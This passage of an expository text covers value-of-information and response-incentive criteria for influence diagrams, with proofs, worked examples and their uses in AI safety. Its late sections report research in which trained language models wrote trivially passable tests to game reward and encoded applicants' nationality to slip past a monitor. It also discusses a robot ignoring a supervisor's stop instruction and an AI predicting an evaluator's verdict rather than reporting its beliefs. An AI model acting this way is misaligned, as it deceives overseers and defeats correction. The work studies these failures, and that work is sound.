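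| Each later fork, Fⱼ | A string of fair bits, one for each value of the string before it |
| First collider, W₁ | The single bit F₁[x] |
| Each later collider, Wⱼ | The single bit Fⱼ[Fⱼ₋₁] |
| Auxiliary path | Copies the collider's bit towards U |

In this model, the agent copies at its decisions just as the chance nodes do, but it is free to choose another rule. If several paths pass through one node, the node carries a separate value for each. (If an auxiliary path also enters the info path's starting point, x includes the bit it carries.)

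Each info path contributes at most 1 to the total utility. If the path has no colliders, it carries x directly to U, and the agent earns 1 if the control path delivers the same value. If it has colliders, the control and auxiliary paths deliver a report made up of x and the colliders' bits, and the agent earns 1 if the report fits the last fork, F<sub>J</sub>.

The strings get longer very quickly. If x is one bit, F₁ has 2 bits, F₂ has 4, F₃ has 16 and F₄ has 65,536. But each collider reveals only one bit, whereas later colliders in the model for sufficient recall gave the agent whole strings. That would be risky here, because a decision that could pass on a whole string could also send x through the same channel.

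### Consistent and compatible reports

Only the last fork on an info path leads to U without passing through a collider, so utility can't depend directly on x or on the earlier strings. Carey and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for a report to be correct.

A report is *consistent* if it gives the actual value of x and the actual bit from every collider. It is *compatible* with F<sub>J</sub> if *some* choice of x and the earlier strings would make it consistent. The agent earns 1 for any compatible report, even if it is inconsistent.

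The messenger example has only one fork. Suppose X is 0 and F is 01, meaning that F[0] = 0 and F[1] = 1. The answer (0, 0) is consistent. The answer (1, 1) is inconsistent because it names the wrong position, but it is compatible with F and earns 1. However, the team sees only that F[0] = 0. They would have seen the same thing if F had been 00, and then (1, 1) would have earned nothing.

With two forks, an inconsistent report can fail even if the lie concerns only x. Suppose x is 0 and F₁ is 01, so the first collider shows F₁[0] = 0. F₂ has four bits, at positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the second collider shows the bit at position 01. Suppose this bit is 1. The consistent report is then (0, 0, 1). An agent that instead reports (1, 0, 1) claims that x is 1.

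The false report is compatible with F₂ if a string with a 0 in position 1 picks out a 1 from F₂. The only such strings are 00 and 10.

| F₂[00] | F₂[01] | F₂[10] | F₂[11] | Utility from (0, 0, 1) | Utility from (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can't tell these two rows apart, because it sees only the bit at position 01. It therefore can't be certain that the false report will earn anything.

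Carey and colleagues prove that this is true in general. For any inconsistent report, they start at the first place where it is wrong and choose the remaining strings so that the colliders show the same bits as before but the report is no longer compatible. At each later fork, they put the correct bit at the true position and the opposite of the reported bit everywhere else. Any other history that could have justified the report then points to a wrong bit.

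All the strings are equally likely, so the agent sometimes faces the ones we just constructed. It can therefore earn the maximum with certainty only if its reports are always consistent. This is why the utility can enforce a correct value of x without depending on x directly.

### Counting the bits

Now suppose we delete the link X → D and some policy still earns the maximum. We can assume this policy is deterministic. Every info path must contribute 1 with certainty, so all k bits of x must reach U unchanged along the control path. To show that this is impossible, we need to bound how much the agent can learn and pass on in other ways.

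Let b be the largest number of observations at any decision, and c the largest number of chosen paths through any node. None of D's remaining observations is on the control path. Any observation on an info path is a collider, which carries one bit, apart from the exception described below. An observation on an auxiliary path also carries one bit for that path.

**The next node on the control path is not a decision.** Chance nodes then copy D's action towards U. If there is a later decision on the control path, its info path leaves the control path at one of these chance nodes, which rewards the agent for delivering exactly the value chosen at D. D's action must therefore take at least 2ᵏ different values. But the remaining observations at D provide at most bc bits, so they have at most 2ᵇᶜ combinations. If k is greater than bc, a deterministic rule can't produce 2ᵏ different actions from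 these combinations. The messenger example belongs to this case because the next node after D₂ is U.

**The next node is a decision, D′.** This argument can now fail, because the agent may also see X at D′. If so, it doesn't need D to tell it x. Consider a graph with these arrows:

- X → D, X → D′ and X → U
- F → D and F → U
- D → D′ and D′ → U

Let X be a fair bit, F two fair bits, and D one bit. U is 1 if D′ = F[X] and 0 otherwise. The agent sees X at both decisions but F only at D. If it sees X at D, it can send F[X] to D′ and earn 1. If it doesn't, it won't know which bit of F it will need. It could send F[0], which is enough when X is 0 but leaves it guessing when X is 1, so it earns 0.75 on average. No other one-bit message does better, so X has a value of 0.25 for D, even though the agent also sees X at D′.

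In the general proof, F is the first fork on the info path from D, and it has 2ᵏ bits. The agent sees this whole string at D, and it is the exception to the one-bit limit. Suppose that for two different strings, it would take the same action at D whatever its other observations were. The strings differ in at least one position. When x is that position, the agent passes on the same message for both strings, although the correct bit is different. Its report must then be wrong for one of them. (The later forks can be constant strings, so that the later colliders don't reveal which string it was.)

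The agent must therefore respond differently to every possible string, of which there are

$$2^{2^k}.$$

A response is a choice of action for each combination of D's other observations. D has at most 2ᵏ⁺ᶜ actions, with k bits for the control path and up to one for each of the other paths. The other observations have at most 2ᵇᶜ combinations. The number of different responses is therefore at most

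$$\left(2^{k+c}\right)^{2^{bc}} = 2^{(k+c)\,2^{bc}}.$$

If k is large enough that

$$2^k > (k+c)\,2^{bc},$$

there are more strings than responses, so the agent must respond in the same way to at least two strings. This contradicts the assumption that the policy earns the maximum. The left side of the inequality grows much faster than the right as k increases, so a suitable k always exists. The same k is also greater than bc, as the first case requires.

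Carey and colleagues print a requirement that is too weak, 2ᵏ > (k + c)bc, because it uses bc where it should use 2ᵇᶜ, the number of combinations of other observations. With b = 2 and c = 4, their formula allows k = 7, but even the first case needs k to be greater than 8. The corrected formula requires k to be at least 13. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, because we can make k as large as we like.

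The second case also needs a small repair. Carey and colleagues assume that the info path from D leaves the control path at D. But in the message graph, it runs back along the control path from D to X before continuing to U. This can happen only if no other decision observes X, so if we delete X → D, the agent can learn about x only through one-bit signals. If k is larger than the total number of these signals at all its decisions, the agent can't report all k bits of x, so a large enough k works here too.

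### What the theorem covers

If a graph satisfies A, B and C, no sound graphical criterion can rule out any of its links. The theorem covers past decisions as well as chance observations, and it doesn't require an order for solving the decisions.

The theorem provides a separate model for each link. In the repaired messenger model, X has value for D₂ but not for D₁, because the messenger can pass on W. Theorem 8 guarantees that there is a different model in which X does have value for D₁.

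These models can be very artificial. With k = 13, the first fork has 8,192 bits, and a second fork would have 2⁸¹⁹² bits. The proof shows only that hiding X causes some loss, not how much. In small graphs, we can often find a much simpler model by hand.

The restriction to one utility node also matters. If a graph has several, we can merge them into one and check whether the merged graph satisfies the assumptions. But a model on the merged graph may not fit the original, because the merged utility can depend on how any of its parents compare, whereas each original utility depends only on its own parents.

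Theorem 8 is not a generalisation of Theorem 7, the completeness result for sufficient recall. It leaves out some simple graphs that Theorem 7 covers. Suppose a farmer sees his pig's health in each of two months, X₁ and X₂, and chooses a treatment each time, D₁ and D₂. The arrows are:

- X₁ → D₁, X₁ → X₂ and D₁ → X₂
- X₂ → D₂, X₂ → U and D₂ → U

Seeing X₁ can help the farmer choose the first treatment. For example, let X₁ be a fair bit, let X₂ be 1 if D₁ matches X₁ and 0 otherwise, and let U equal X₂. The farmer earns 1 if he sees X₁ and 0.5 on average if he doesn't. The graph has sufficient recall, and Theorem 7 correctly classifies X₁ as potentially valuable.

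But the link X₁ → D₁ violates C. All the information that X₁ carries about utility passes through the farmer's action or X₂, and C conditions on both. It conditions on X₂ even though the farmer sees X₂ too late to use it when he chooses D₁. Many ordinary problems have this structure because agents often see the results of their earlier actions.

Under Lee and Bareinboim's criterion, we can't drop X₁ here either. If we drop X₁ and keep X₂, their first condition holds, but their second and third can't both hold. The third requires X₁ to come before D₁, and D₁ before X₂. The second then requires X₂ to be independent of X₁ given D₁, but it isn't, because the pig's earlier health affects its later health. Theorem 8 is only about the first condition, so it can't show that the criterion is right to keep this link.

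## Cases of imperfect recall that remain undecided

Without sufficient recall, the two main results leave some links unclassified. For these links, Lee and Bareinboim's criterion doesn't show that the observation is worthless, and Theorem 8 doesn't show that it could have value. A model made by hand sometimes settles the question, but for other links nobody knows whether the observation could have value.

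### Where the two results leave a gap

One link that violates assumption C can stop Theorem 8 from applying to a graph, as the app's reading did in the example of the two friends. There, Lee and Bareinboim's criterion lets us delete both links from the app, which leaves a smaller graph that satisfies all three assumptions. The weather therefore has value in some model on the smaller graph, and this model also fits the original graph if the app always shows the same reading.

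This trick can fail if the deleted observation has to vary in the model. Restoring its link may then give the agent a substitute for the observation we are testing, as when two screens both show the step count.

Cases are harder when the link we are testing violates C itself. Lee and Bareinboim's condition I may then hold, and conditions II and III and the fix operation determine whether the criterion lets us drop the observation. Carey and colleagues point out that conditions II and III are weak separately but strong together. Without hidden variables, any order that starts with the kept observations satisfies condition II but may violate condition III.

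The two conditions conflict when we want to drop X but keep an observation C that depends directly on X and on a decision made with knowledge of X, as in the example of the farmer's two treatments. Theorem 8 does not determine whether X can have value in such a graph.

### Lemma 26

Carey and colleagues' next step was to look for info paths and control paths in these graphs. Their Lemma 26 covers attempts to drop a single observation X, with no hidden variables. The set **D** includes every decision that observes X, and **K** contains everything else that these decisions observe, apart from members of **D**. (The lemma's wording requires **D** to include all of X's children, but in the paper's own examples some of those children aren't decisions.)

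Suppose the graph satisfies assumptions A and B, but no order satisfies conditions I to III. Then there is a node N, which is either U or a member of **K**, with two paths leading to it:

- an info path from X to N, which is open given ⌈**D** ∪ **K**⌉
- a control path from some decision in **D** to N

To prove this, we choose an order that satisfies condition III and puts variables after X only when condition III requires it. Condition I or II must then fail.

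If condition I fails, there is an open path from a policy node to U. The path must go through that node's decision and then back to one of the decision's observations. This observation must be X, because we condition on all the others. The part of the path from X to U is the info path, and assumption A provides the control path.

If condition II fails, there is an open path from X to some kept observation N that comes after X. (Condition II also mentions the policy nodes of earlier decisions, but Carey and colleagues show that if one of those has an open path to N, so does X.) We put N after X only because we had to, so some decision observes X and affects N, which gives us the control path.

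If N is a kept observation, we still have to explain why the agent would care about N. To do this, we can apply the lemma to N and repeat until the paths reach U. We may also need to do the same for observations along a control path. In the two-decision example from the proof for sufficient recall, the lemma first gives the info path X → U and the control path D → V → D′ → U. Applying it again to V gives V → X′ ← Q′ → U and D′ → U. We used these paths to build a model in which X has value.

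However, the lemma proves only that the paths exist. In the earlier proofs, the agent could not observe a fork or chain node on an info path at any other decision. Here it may be able to, and it can then use what it learns to do without X.

### Hiding an observation that leaks

Carey and colleagues show the problem in a graph that resembles the earlier example of the messenger. The arrows are:

- X → D₁ and F → D₁
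- X → C and D₁ → C
- X → D, D₁ → D and C → D
- C → U, F → U and D → U

The messenger sees X and F and chooses D₁. The second team member sees X, the message D₁ and the chance node C, and chooses D. We want to know whether X can have value for D.

Theorem 8 doesn't apply, because the messenger sees F and the second member sees C. Conditioning on these two nodes blocks every path from X to U that assumption C could use. We can't use Lee and Bareinboim's criterion to drop X at both decisions, because C depends on X and D₁, so conditions II and III conflict as described above. If we drop X only at D, condition I fails, because the path X → D₁ ← F → U is open when we don't condition on F.

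There are two pairs of paths to work with. The first has the info path X → D₁ ← F → U and the control path D → U. The second has the info path X → C and the control path D₁ → C.

Suppose we follow the approach of Theorem 8. Let X be a fair bit and F two fair bits. The first pair of paths gives the team 1 if the second member names a position i and the correct bit F[i]. The messenger is supposed to help by sending F[X]. The second pair gives the team another 1 if the messenger reports X correctly to C. The messenger needs to send two bits, F[X] and X. But the second member sees the whole message and can read X from it. The team earns 2 whether or not the second member observes X directly, so observing X has no value.

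To fix this, Carey and colleagues hide X from the second member's other observations. They limit the messenger to one bit, and they make C a noisy copy of X that is right 99% of the time. The second member still names a position i and a bit j, and the utility is

$$U = 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\,j = F[i]\,\} + \mathbf{1}\{\,i = C\,\}.$$

The table compares the best policy when the second member sees X with the two main alternatives when they don't.

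| Does the second member see X? | Message | Answer (i, j) | Average from naming a correct bit | Average from matching C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | F[X] | (X, D₁) | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| No | F[X] | (C, D₁) | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| No | F[0] | (0, D₁) | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the second row, the answer gives the wrong position 1% of the time. The bit is wrong in half of those cases, so the team loses 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 on average. No policy without X does better than 10.95, so X is worth 10.99 − 10.95 = 0.04 to the second member.

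This settles the question for this graph, because one model with positive value is enough. Since Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is sound, this also means that no other choice of sets or order would have let us drop X.

X has value here only because C is noisy and the first reward is greater than 2. If C were a perfect copy, the second member could read X from it. When C is wrong, a second member who sees X can either name X, which earns the first reward for certain, or name C, which earns 1 plus half the first reward on average. If the first reward were 2 or less, naming C would be at least as good, and the team would lose nothing by always naming C. With a first reward of 10 and an error rate of e, X is worth 4e for error rates up to 10%. At higher error rates, a team without X does better to agree on position 0 in advance, so X is worth at most 0.4.

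### When other decisions carry the hidden value

Concealing X doesn't always work. Carey and colleagues add two decisions, D₂ and D₃, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The agent is now meant to copy C at D₂ and D₂ at D₃. The second reward depends on whether the position named at D matches the value passed along this way, so C affects the utility only through D₂ and D₃.

We might expect X to keep its value, because C is still noisy and the messenger can still send only one bit. But the agent doesn't have to copy C. Carey and colleagues give this policy:

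- D₁ = F[X]
- D₂ = X ⊕ X
- D₃ = D₂ ⊕ X
- at D, name position D₂ ⊕ D₃ and bit D₁

Since X ⊕ X is always 0, D₃ equals X, and so does D₂ ⊕ D₃. The agent names position X with the correct bit, which earns 10, and the position matches D₃, which earns another 1. The total is always 11, and no policy can earn more even if the agent sees X at D, so X has zero value for D in this model.

(This assumes that the second reward compares the position with D₃. The formula printed in Carey's thesis compares it with D₂, and the policy above would then earn only 10.5. The conclusion is the same, because the agent could copy X at D₂ and name position D₂, which earns 11.)

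The exclusive-or isn't really needed here, since D₃ alone reveals X. It would matter if we found some way to force the agent to deliver C correctly at D₃. The agent could then choose D₂ = C ⊕ X and D₃ = D₂ ⊕ X:

| X | C | D₂ = C ⊕ X | D₃ = D₂ ⊕ X | D₂ ⊕ D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D₃ always equals C, as required, but the agent can still recover X exactly by combining the two actions. It earns 10.99, the most it could earn with X if D₃ had to equal C. Carey and colleagues call this superimposing X on the other decisions. It can happen even when each decision looks right on its own.

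Giving D₂ and D₃ only one available action each doesn't help either. They could no longer carry X, but they also couldn't carry C to the utility, so the second reward would stop depending on X. The messenger could then always send F[0], and the second member could always answer about position 0. In this design, X is worth knowing only if the decisions have enough freedom, and the agent can use that freedom to send X to itself.

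This shows only that one way of building a model fails to give X positive value. X also has zero value in the coin game that pays X + D, even though other models on that game's graph give it positive value. To show that X can't have positive value on the undecided graph, we would need an argument that covers every model on it, and Carey and colleagues don't offer one. They conclude that the problem needs new ideas.

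### What would settle the question

To prove Lee and Bareinboim's criterion complete, one would have to show that for every link it can't delete under any choice of sets and order, the observation has value in some model on the graph. Lemma 26 may be a first step, but it doesn't cover attempts to drop several variables together or to use hidden variables. It also doesn't cover graphs that satisfy conditions I to III but fail the test with the fix operation.

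Completeness could be refuted with a single graph containing a link that the criterion cannot delete, together with a proof that the observation has zero value in every model. Carey and colleagues suggest that graphs like their last one could be a starting point if the criterion is incomplete.

A computer search over small models could prove that an observation can have value, but it couldn't prove that it can't, because a model with larger variables might give the observation value. In the original messenger example, a search limited to one-bit variables would find no value for X, although X has value when F and the answer are two bits long.

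Even a proof for individual links might not settle Lee and Bareinboim's original question about minimal policy spaces, which requires one model that works for every smaller policy space. We could try to combine the models for each link into one large model, but the agent might then use its actions in one part to carry information that it needs in another.

Nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample since 2024. Other recent work on imperfect recall mostly starts from a decision tree, which lists every possible sequence of chance events and actions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that finding the best strategy in such a tree is equivalent to maximising a polynomial whose variables are the agent's action probabilities. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) distinguishes players who forget only their own actions from those who also forget what they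 learned from chance events. It also cites a proof that deciding whether a single player can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, even if the player is never absent-minded. These results are about solving a problem whose details are known, whereas a graphical criterion has to cover every model on a graph.

### The value of recall

The closest recent results concern the *value of recall*, a measure of how much a player gains from perfect recall. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) introduced this measure. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) define it as the ratio of the best expected payoff with perfect recall to the best expected payoff without it. They ask how large this ratio can be when the payoffs can be any nonnegative numbers but the tree, its probabilities and what the agent can tell apart are fixed.

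The largest possible ratio between an agent's best expected payoffs with and without perfect recall can be calculated from graphs. Each deterministic policy with perfect recall has a graph, with a point for every outcome the policy can reach. Two points are joined if no deterministic policy of a forgetful agent could reach both outcomes. The ratio is the largest *fractional chromatic number* of these graphs, which is the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours if a point may be partly one colour and partly another. If an agent sees a coin, forgets it and then has to name it, the two correct outcomes conflict, so the ratio is 2. If five outcomes form a ring and each conflicts only with the two next to it, the ratio is 2.5.

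Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the ratio reaches a given threshold is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. "Complete" here refers to computational difficulty, not to the completeness of a criterion. Finding the size of the gain is hard, but it is easy to check whether two outcomes conflict, and the ratio can exceed 1 whenever they do.

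This doesn't settle the question for influence diagrams, because payoffs in the tree can depend on everything that happened, while U can depend only on its parents. In the graph X → D → U, observing the coin X has no value in any model. But in a tree of the same problem with unrestricted payoffs, we can reward the agent for matching the coin, and observing it then doubles the agent's expected payoff. An influence diagram also corresponds to infinitely many trees, since its variables can have any number of values.

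## What the criteria show about AI agents, and what they leave out

To predict an agent's behaviour from the value of information, we have to assume its policy is optimal. If an observation has positive value, every policy that ignores it has less than the maximum expected utility, so an optimal agent must use it. An optimal agent doesn't need an observation with zero value, but it may use one anyway.

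We can relax the assumption of optimality a little. If X is worth v to the agent, any policy that ignores X falls short of the maximum by at least v. So an agent that falls short by less than v must be using X.

### Response incentives

An agent can also react to variables that it never observes, because they influence things that it does observe. Everitt and colleagues define a variable X as having a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to X. To make this precise, they put all the randomness in a model into background variables, which together with the policy determine the value of every node. Write D(ε) for the agent's action when the background variables have the values ε, and D<sub>x</sub>(ε) for its action if someone also sets X to x. The policy responds to X if, for some x and ε,

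$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

Theorem 12 of the same paper gives a sound and complete criterion for response incentives in graphs with one decision, D. We first remove the links to D from all nonrequisite observations. Some model then has a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path still leads from X to D.

If no such path remains, X does not influence any requisite observation. Some optimal policy uses only those observations, so changing X never changes what that policy does. If a path remains, we can choose a model in which it carries information the agent needs.

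### Choosing whom to interview

Suppose a hiring system sees each applicant's first name and whether they have taken a career break. It decides whether to interview them, and its utility depends on how well they would do in the job. The arrows are:

- gender → name and gender → break
- break → performance
- name → decision and break → decision
- performance → utility and decision → utility

The name is nonrequisite because it is informative about performance only through gender and the break, and the system already observes the break. The break is requisite, so the path gender → break → decision remains after we remove the link from the name to the decision, and gender can have a response incentive. But observing gender directly would have no value to this system, because it already observes the break.

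A policy is *counterfactually fair* if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as gender, and everything it influences would not change the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive in a model exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. Finding a response incentive therefore shows more than finding that gender influences one of the system's inputs, which only makes unfairness possible.

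Hiding the career break, an obvious remedy, makes the name requisite, because the name is a clue to gender and so to the break. Suppose that half the applicants are women, that names reveal gender, and that 60% of women and 20% of men have taken a break. An applicant would do well with probability 0.3 after a break and 0.7 otherwise. Interviewing someone has utility 1 if they would do well and −1 if they wouldn't, and rejecting them has utility 0.

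| What the system sees | Best rule | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break and name | Interview if no break | 40% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Name only | Interview men | 0% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Neither | Interview everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |

Hiding only the break makes the system reject every woman. Hiding both inputs removes every path from gender to the decision. Gender then has positive value of information, since seeing it would raise expected utility from 0.08 to 0.12, but no response incentive. That value is a warning about future inputs, because the system would make use of any new one that happened to reveal gender. (In the grade-prediction example, hiding the high school was enough, because nothing else the model saw depended on race.)

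van Merwijk and colleagues leave response incentives with several decisions to future work. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the question by changing the inputs instead of removing them. It builds on a result that if we replace an agent's observations and rewards with versions that don't depend on a person's actual sensitive attribute, every policy based on them is counterfactually fair, including the optimal one. This could preserve useful information that deleting a link would destroy, but someone has to work out the right transformation.

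### An instruction to stop

In fairness problems we usually want to avoid a response incentive, but we might want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot is running a machine. A supervisor can see whether there is a danger, F, and gives an instruction, X, to stop or carry on. The robot sees only X and chooses D.

If the robot's utility U doesn't depend on the danger F, X is nonrequisite, and in every model some optimal policy ignores the supervisor. If there is an arrow from F to U, X is requisite and can have a response incentive. But if the robot can see F itself, X is nonrequisite again, because the supervisor can't tell the robot anything new.

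Even in the middle case, whether the robot stops depends on the probabilities and utilities. Suppose there is danger 10% of the time and the instruction is right 90% of the time. Stopping has utility 0, carrying on safely has utility 1, and carrying on in danger has utility −5. After an instruction to stop, the chance of danger is 50%, so carrying on has an expected utility of −2 and the robot stops. The instruction raises the robot's expected utility from 0.4 to 0.76. If the designers had set the utility of carrying on in danger at −0.5, the graph would be the same, but carrying on would have an expected utility of 0.25 even after an instruction to stop, so the robot would ignore the supervisor.

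A response incentive also isn't an incentive to obey, because a robot that speeds up whenever someone tells it to stop is still responding to the instruction.

### Learning from human orders

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their criterion to a problem with several steps, called a supervision POMDP, in which a human suggests an action to a robot at each step. They assume that the human's policy is already fixed, so the orders are chance nodes. Let F be the human's preferences, which the robot can't see, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be successive states of the world. With orders X₁ and X₂ and robot actions D₁ and D₂, we can draw the problem like this:

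- F → X₁, F → X₂, F → U₂ and F → U₃
- S₁ → X₁ and S₂ → X₂
- X₁ → D₁ and X₂ → D₂
- S₁ → S₂, D₁ → S₂, S₂ → S₃ and D₂ → S₃
- S₂ → U₂ and S₃ → U₃

Each order is requisite because of the paths X₁ ← F → U₂ and X₂ ← F → U₃, so repeated removal deletes nothing. Van Merwijk and colleagues conclude that each order can have positive value. They present this as a formal version of Milli and colleagues' earlier claim that such a robot can learn about its reward from the human's orders.

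This argument has a gap because Theorem 7 doesn't apply to its graph. The robot observes only the current order at each step, so it is memoryless, like the farmer without records. Its first action also affects later states, so the path from the first policy node through D₁, S₂ and S₃ to U₃ is open at the second decision, and the graph lacks sufficient recall.

The conclusion is still right, and we can prove it with a small model. Let F be 0 if the human wants tea and 1 if they want coffee, with equal probability. Each order reveals F, and the robot earns 1 for each correct drink. It earns 2 if it sees both orders, and 1.5 on average if we hide the first order from its first decision, so that order is worth 0.5. We could also let the robot see the current state and remember everything it has seen and done. The graph then has perfect recall, so Theorem 7 applies. The orders are still requisite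 because F remains hidden.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the human and the robot share a goal that only the human knows, and both act on the world. Van Merwijk and colleagues model this by adding an arrow from each human action to the next state. The human's actions can still have positive value. They take this to formalise a claim by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that the robot has an incentive to learn.

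However, the added arrows give the robot a second reason to watch the human. Suppose the robot and the human are carrying a table, the human steps left or right at random, and they succeed only if they go the same way. Seeing the human's step raises their chance of success from 0.5 to 1, although the robot learns nothing about what the human wants. So in this graph, a positive result from the criterion could reflect either learning about preferences or coordination. The two can be told apart in the supervision graph if the robot sees the current state, because every path that makes an order requisite then goes through F.

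Saying that the order "can have positive value" means that in at least one model on the graph, every optimal policy uses the order. The order may still have no value for a particular robot, which might already be confident about what the human wants or might have learned it from earlier orders. The claim also doesn't establish that the robot would act to obtain orders, because the information link provides them automatically. To study that, we would have to add an earlier decision about whether to ask.

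The robot also won't necessarily keep listening to the human. If we add links from F and the current state to the robot's decisions in the supervision graph, the orders become nonrequisite, so a robot that listens only to learn what the human wants has no reason to listen once it knows.

### The pycid library

Software can trace these paths. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that needs only a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes to run the graphical tests. It treats every other node as a chance node. One function checks whether a given variable can have positive value of information, and another lists all the variables that can. Similar functions cover response incentives and control.

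If the user also supplies probabilities and the possible actions, the library can find an optimal policy, its expected utility and the numerical value of an observation. It can also generate random graphs, with or without requiring sufficient recall, which could help users search for counterexamples to a conjecture.

The incentive tests in the 2021 version of *PyCID* handled only one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had added their criterion for several decisions, but the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page for version 0.8.2 still describes the incentive tools as for single-decision diagrams. Anyone analysing a graph with several decisions should therefore check which test the software runs. Development also seems to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *pycid* record, which summarises public data about the code, dates the last change to more than two years before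 early 2026.

### Recent uses in AI safety

Some recent work on AI safety uses influence diagrams to study what an agent would change instead of what it would want to know. An *instrumental control incentive* on X means, roughly, that the agent can gain utility through its influence on X. A diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to the utility U. For example, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It can have an incentive to change users' opinions if that makes their clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, which removes the path through opinions.

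*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to stop agents from learning harmful multi-step plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so the agent can have a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. This removes the paths to later states and rewards from the diagram, along with the control incentives on those states and rewards.

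Farquhar and colleagues also tested this on trained agents. In one task, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were much better. They also found that letting the overseer's approval depend on actual outcomes could bring the bad plans back, as we would expect, since this dependence restores a path from the action through its outcomes to the reward.

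Another of their experiments is close to a test of the value of information, although they don't analyse it that way. A language model rewrites a loan application and then decides whether to accept it. Nationality affects how the loan performs, and a monitor checks the model's notes for mentions of it. If X is the applicant's nationality, D₁ the rewritten application and D₂ the decision, this is essentially the message graph, with arrows X → D₁ → D₂ → U and X → U. Nationality can be valuable at D₁ because the model can encode it in the rewritten application, and with ordinary training the model learned to do this. MONA doesn't reward D₁ for the success of D₂, and with it the model didn't learn to encode nationality.

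These experiments support the predictions, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this kind of behaviour. They also warn that removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is absent, since a model might have learned it another way.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to define honesty, but its main argument doesn't rely on either kind of incentive. It considers an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, with feedback from an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The AI might learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict the evaluator's verdict. Both agents get full reward in training, but they give different answers on code that would fool the evaluator. The paper proves that if a training method doesn't favour one of these equally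 capable agents over the other, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict.

This is a problem for any incentive analysis that takes the training reward as the agent's utility. If the evaluator's blind spots affect only the verdict, information about them has no value to an agent whose goal is to match the truth, but it can be valuable to one whose goal is to match the verdict. We can't tell which diagram to use from the agent's behaviour in training alone.

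### Agents that are not optimal

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies AI advice using the value of information but not influence diagrams. It points out that this value measures how much a signal would help someone who used it optimally, whereas real people may give AI advice too much or too little weight. Trained AI systems can make the same mistakes.

More worryingly, an agent may use observations that are worthless to it. If applicants with certain first names happen to have done well in a finite set of training data, a hiring system could learn that pattern. Even an optimal agent can rely on a worthless observation. If the fitness tracker's distance estimate always matches its step count, a policy that uses the estimate does just as well as one that uses the count, until an update changes how the tracker calculates the estimate.

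The best response to this is to delete the link from the applicant's name to the decision. Soundness guarantees that removing a nonrequisite observation doesn't lower the best attainable utility, and a system that never receives the name can't misuse it. Deleting the link seems to me a better use of the criterion than predicting that the system will ignore the name.

Another difficulty is that telling an agent about an incentive may not change what it does. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two language models on 60 tasks in 240 total runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. This is only weak evidence about influence diagrams, because their utilities usually represent the training reward, not a description in a prompt.

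The diagram can also include some of an agent's limitations. Benthall and Lujan include memory formation in the model, so the agent need not have a perfect reasoner's beliefs.

### Errors in the graph

In the hiring example, the name would be requisite if it affected performance directly, perhaps because customers treated employees differently based on their names. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller has to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. They reply that many of the arrows follow from how people design the agent and its objective. This reply works well for the arrows into the decision and the utility, which the designers choose, but less well for the arrows between gender, career breaks and performance.

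If we aren't sure whether an arrow into a chance or utility node exists, the safe choice is to include it. Any model without that dependence still fits the larger graph, so an observation that is worthless in every model on the larger graph is also worthless in every model on the smaller one. However, we will rule out fewer observations with the larger graph.

Other methods can also help draw parts of the graph. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a suitable causal graph, but someone has to supply that graph first. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that might let us recover the causal relationships from an agent's behaviour. Under certain conditions, if an agent stays close to optimal when we intervene on any part of its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that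 affects its utility. But the method requires us to know the agent's utility, and Friedl and colleagues show that training can leave this undetermined.

### The size of an incentive

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives. In the hiring example, hiding the break lowers the system's expected utility by 0.12 if it still sees the name, but we needed the probabilities to calculate this.

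Berker and colleagues show how to put an upper limit on the gain without knowing the payoffs. They measure the value of recall by the largest factor by which it could multiply the expected payoff, and the same measure works for other kinds of extra information. For example, if a used car is equally likely to be good or bad and no payoff is negative, an inspection that reveals which it is can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. The same limit holds for an influence diagram with those variables and probabilities, because its payoffs are more restricted than a tree's.

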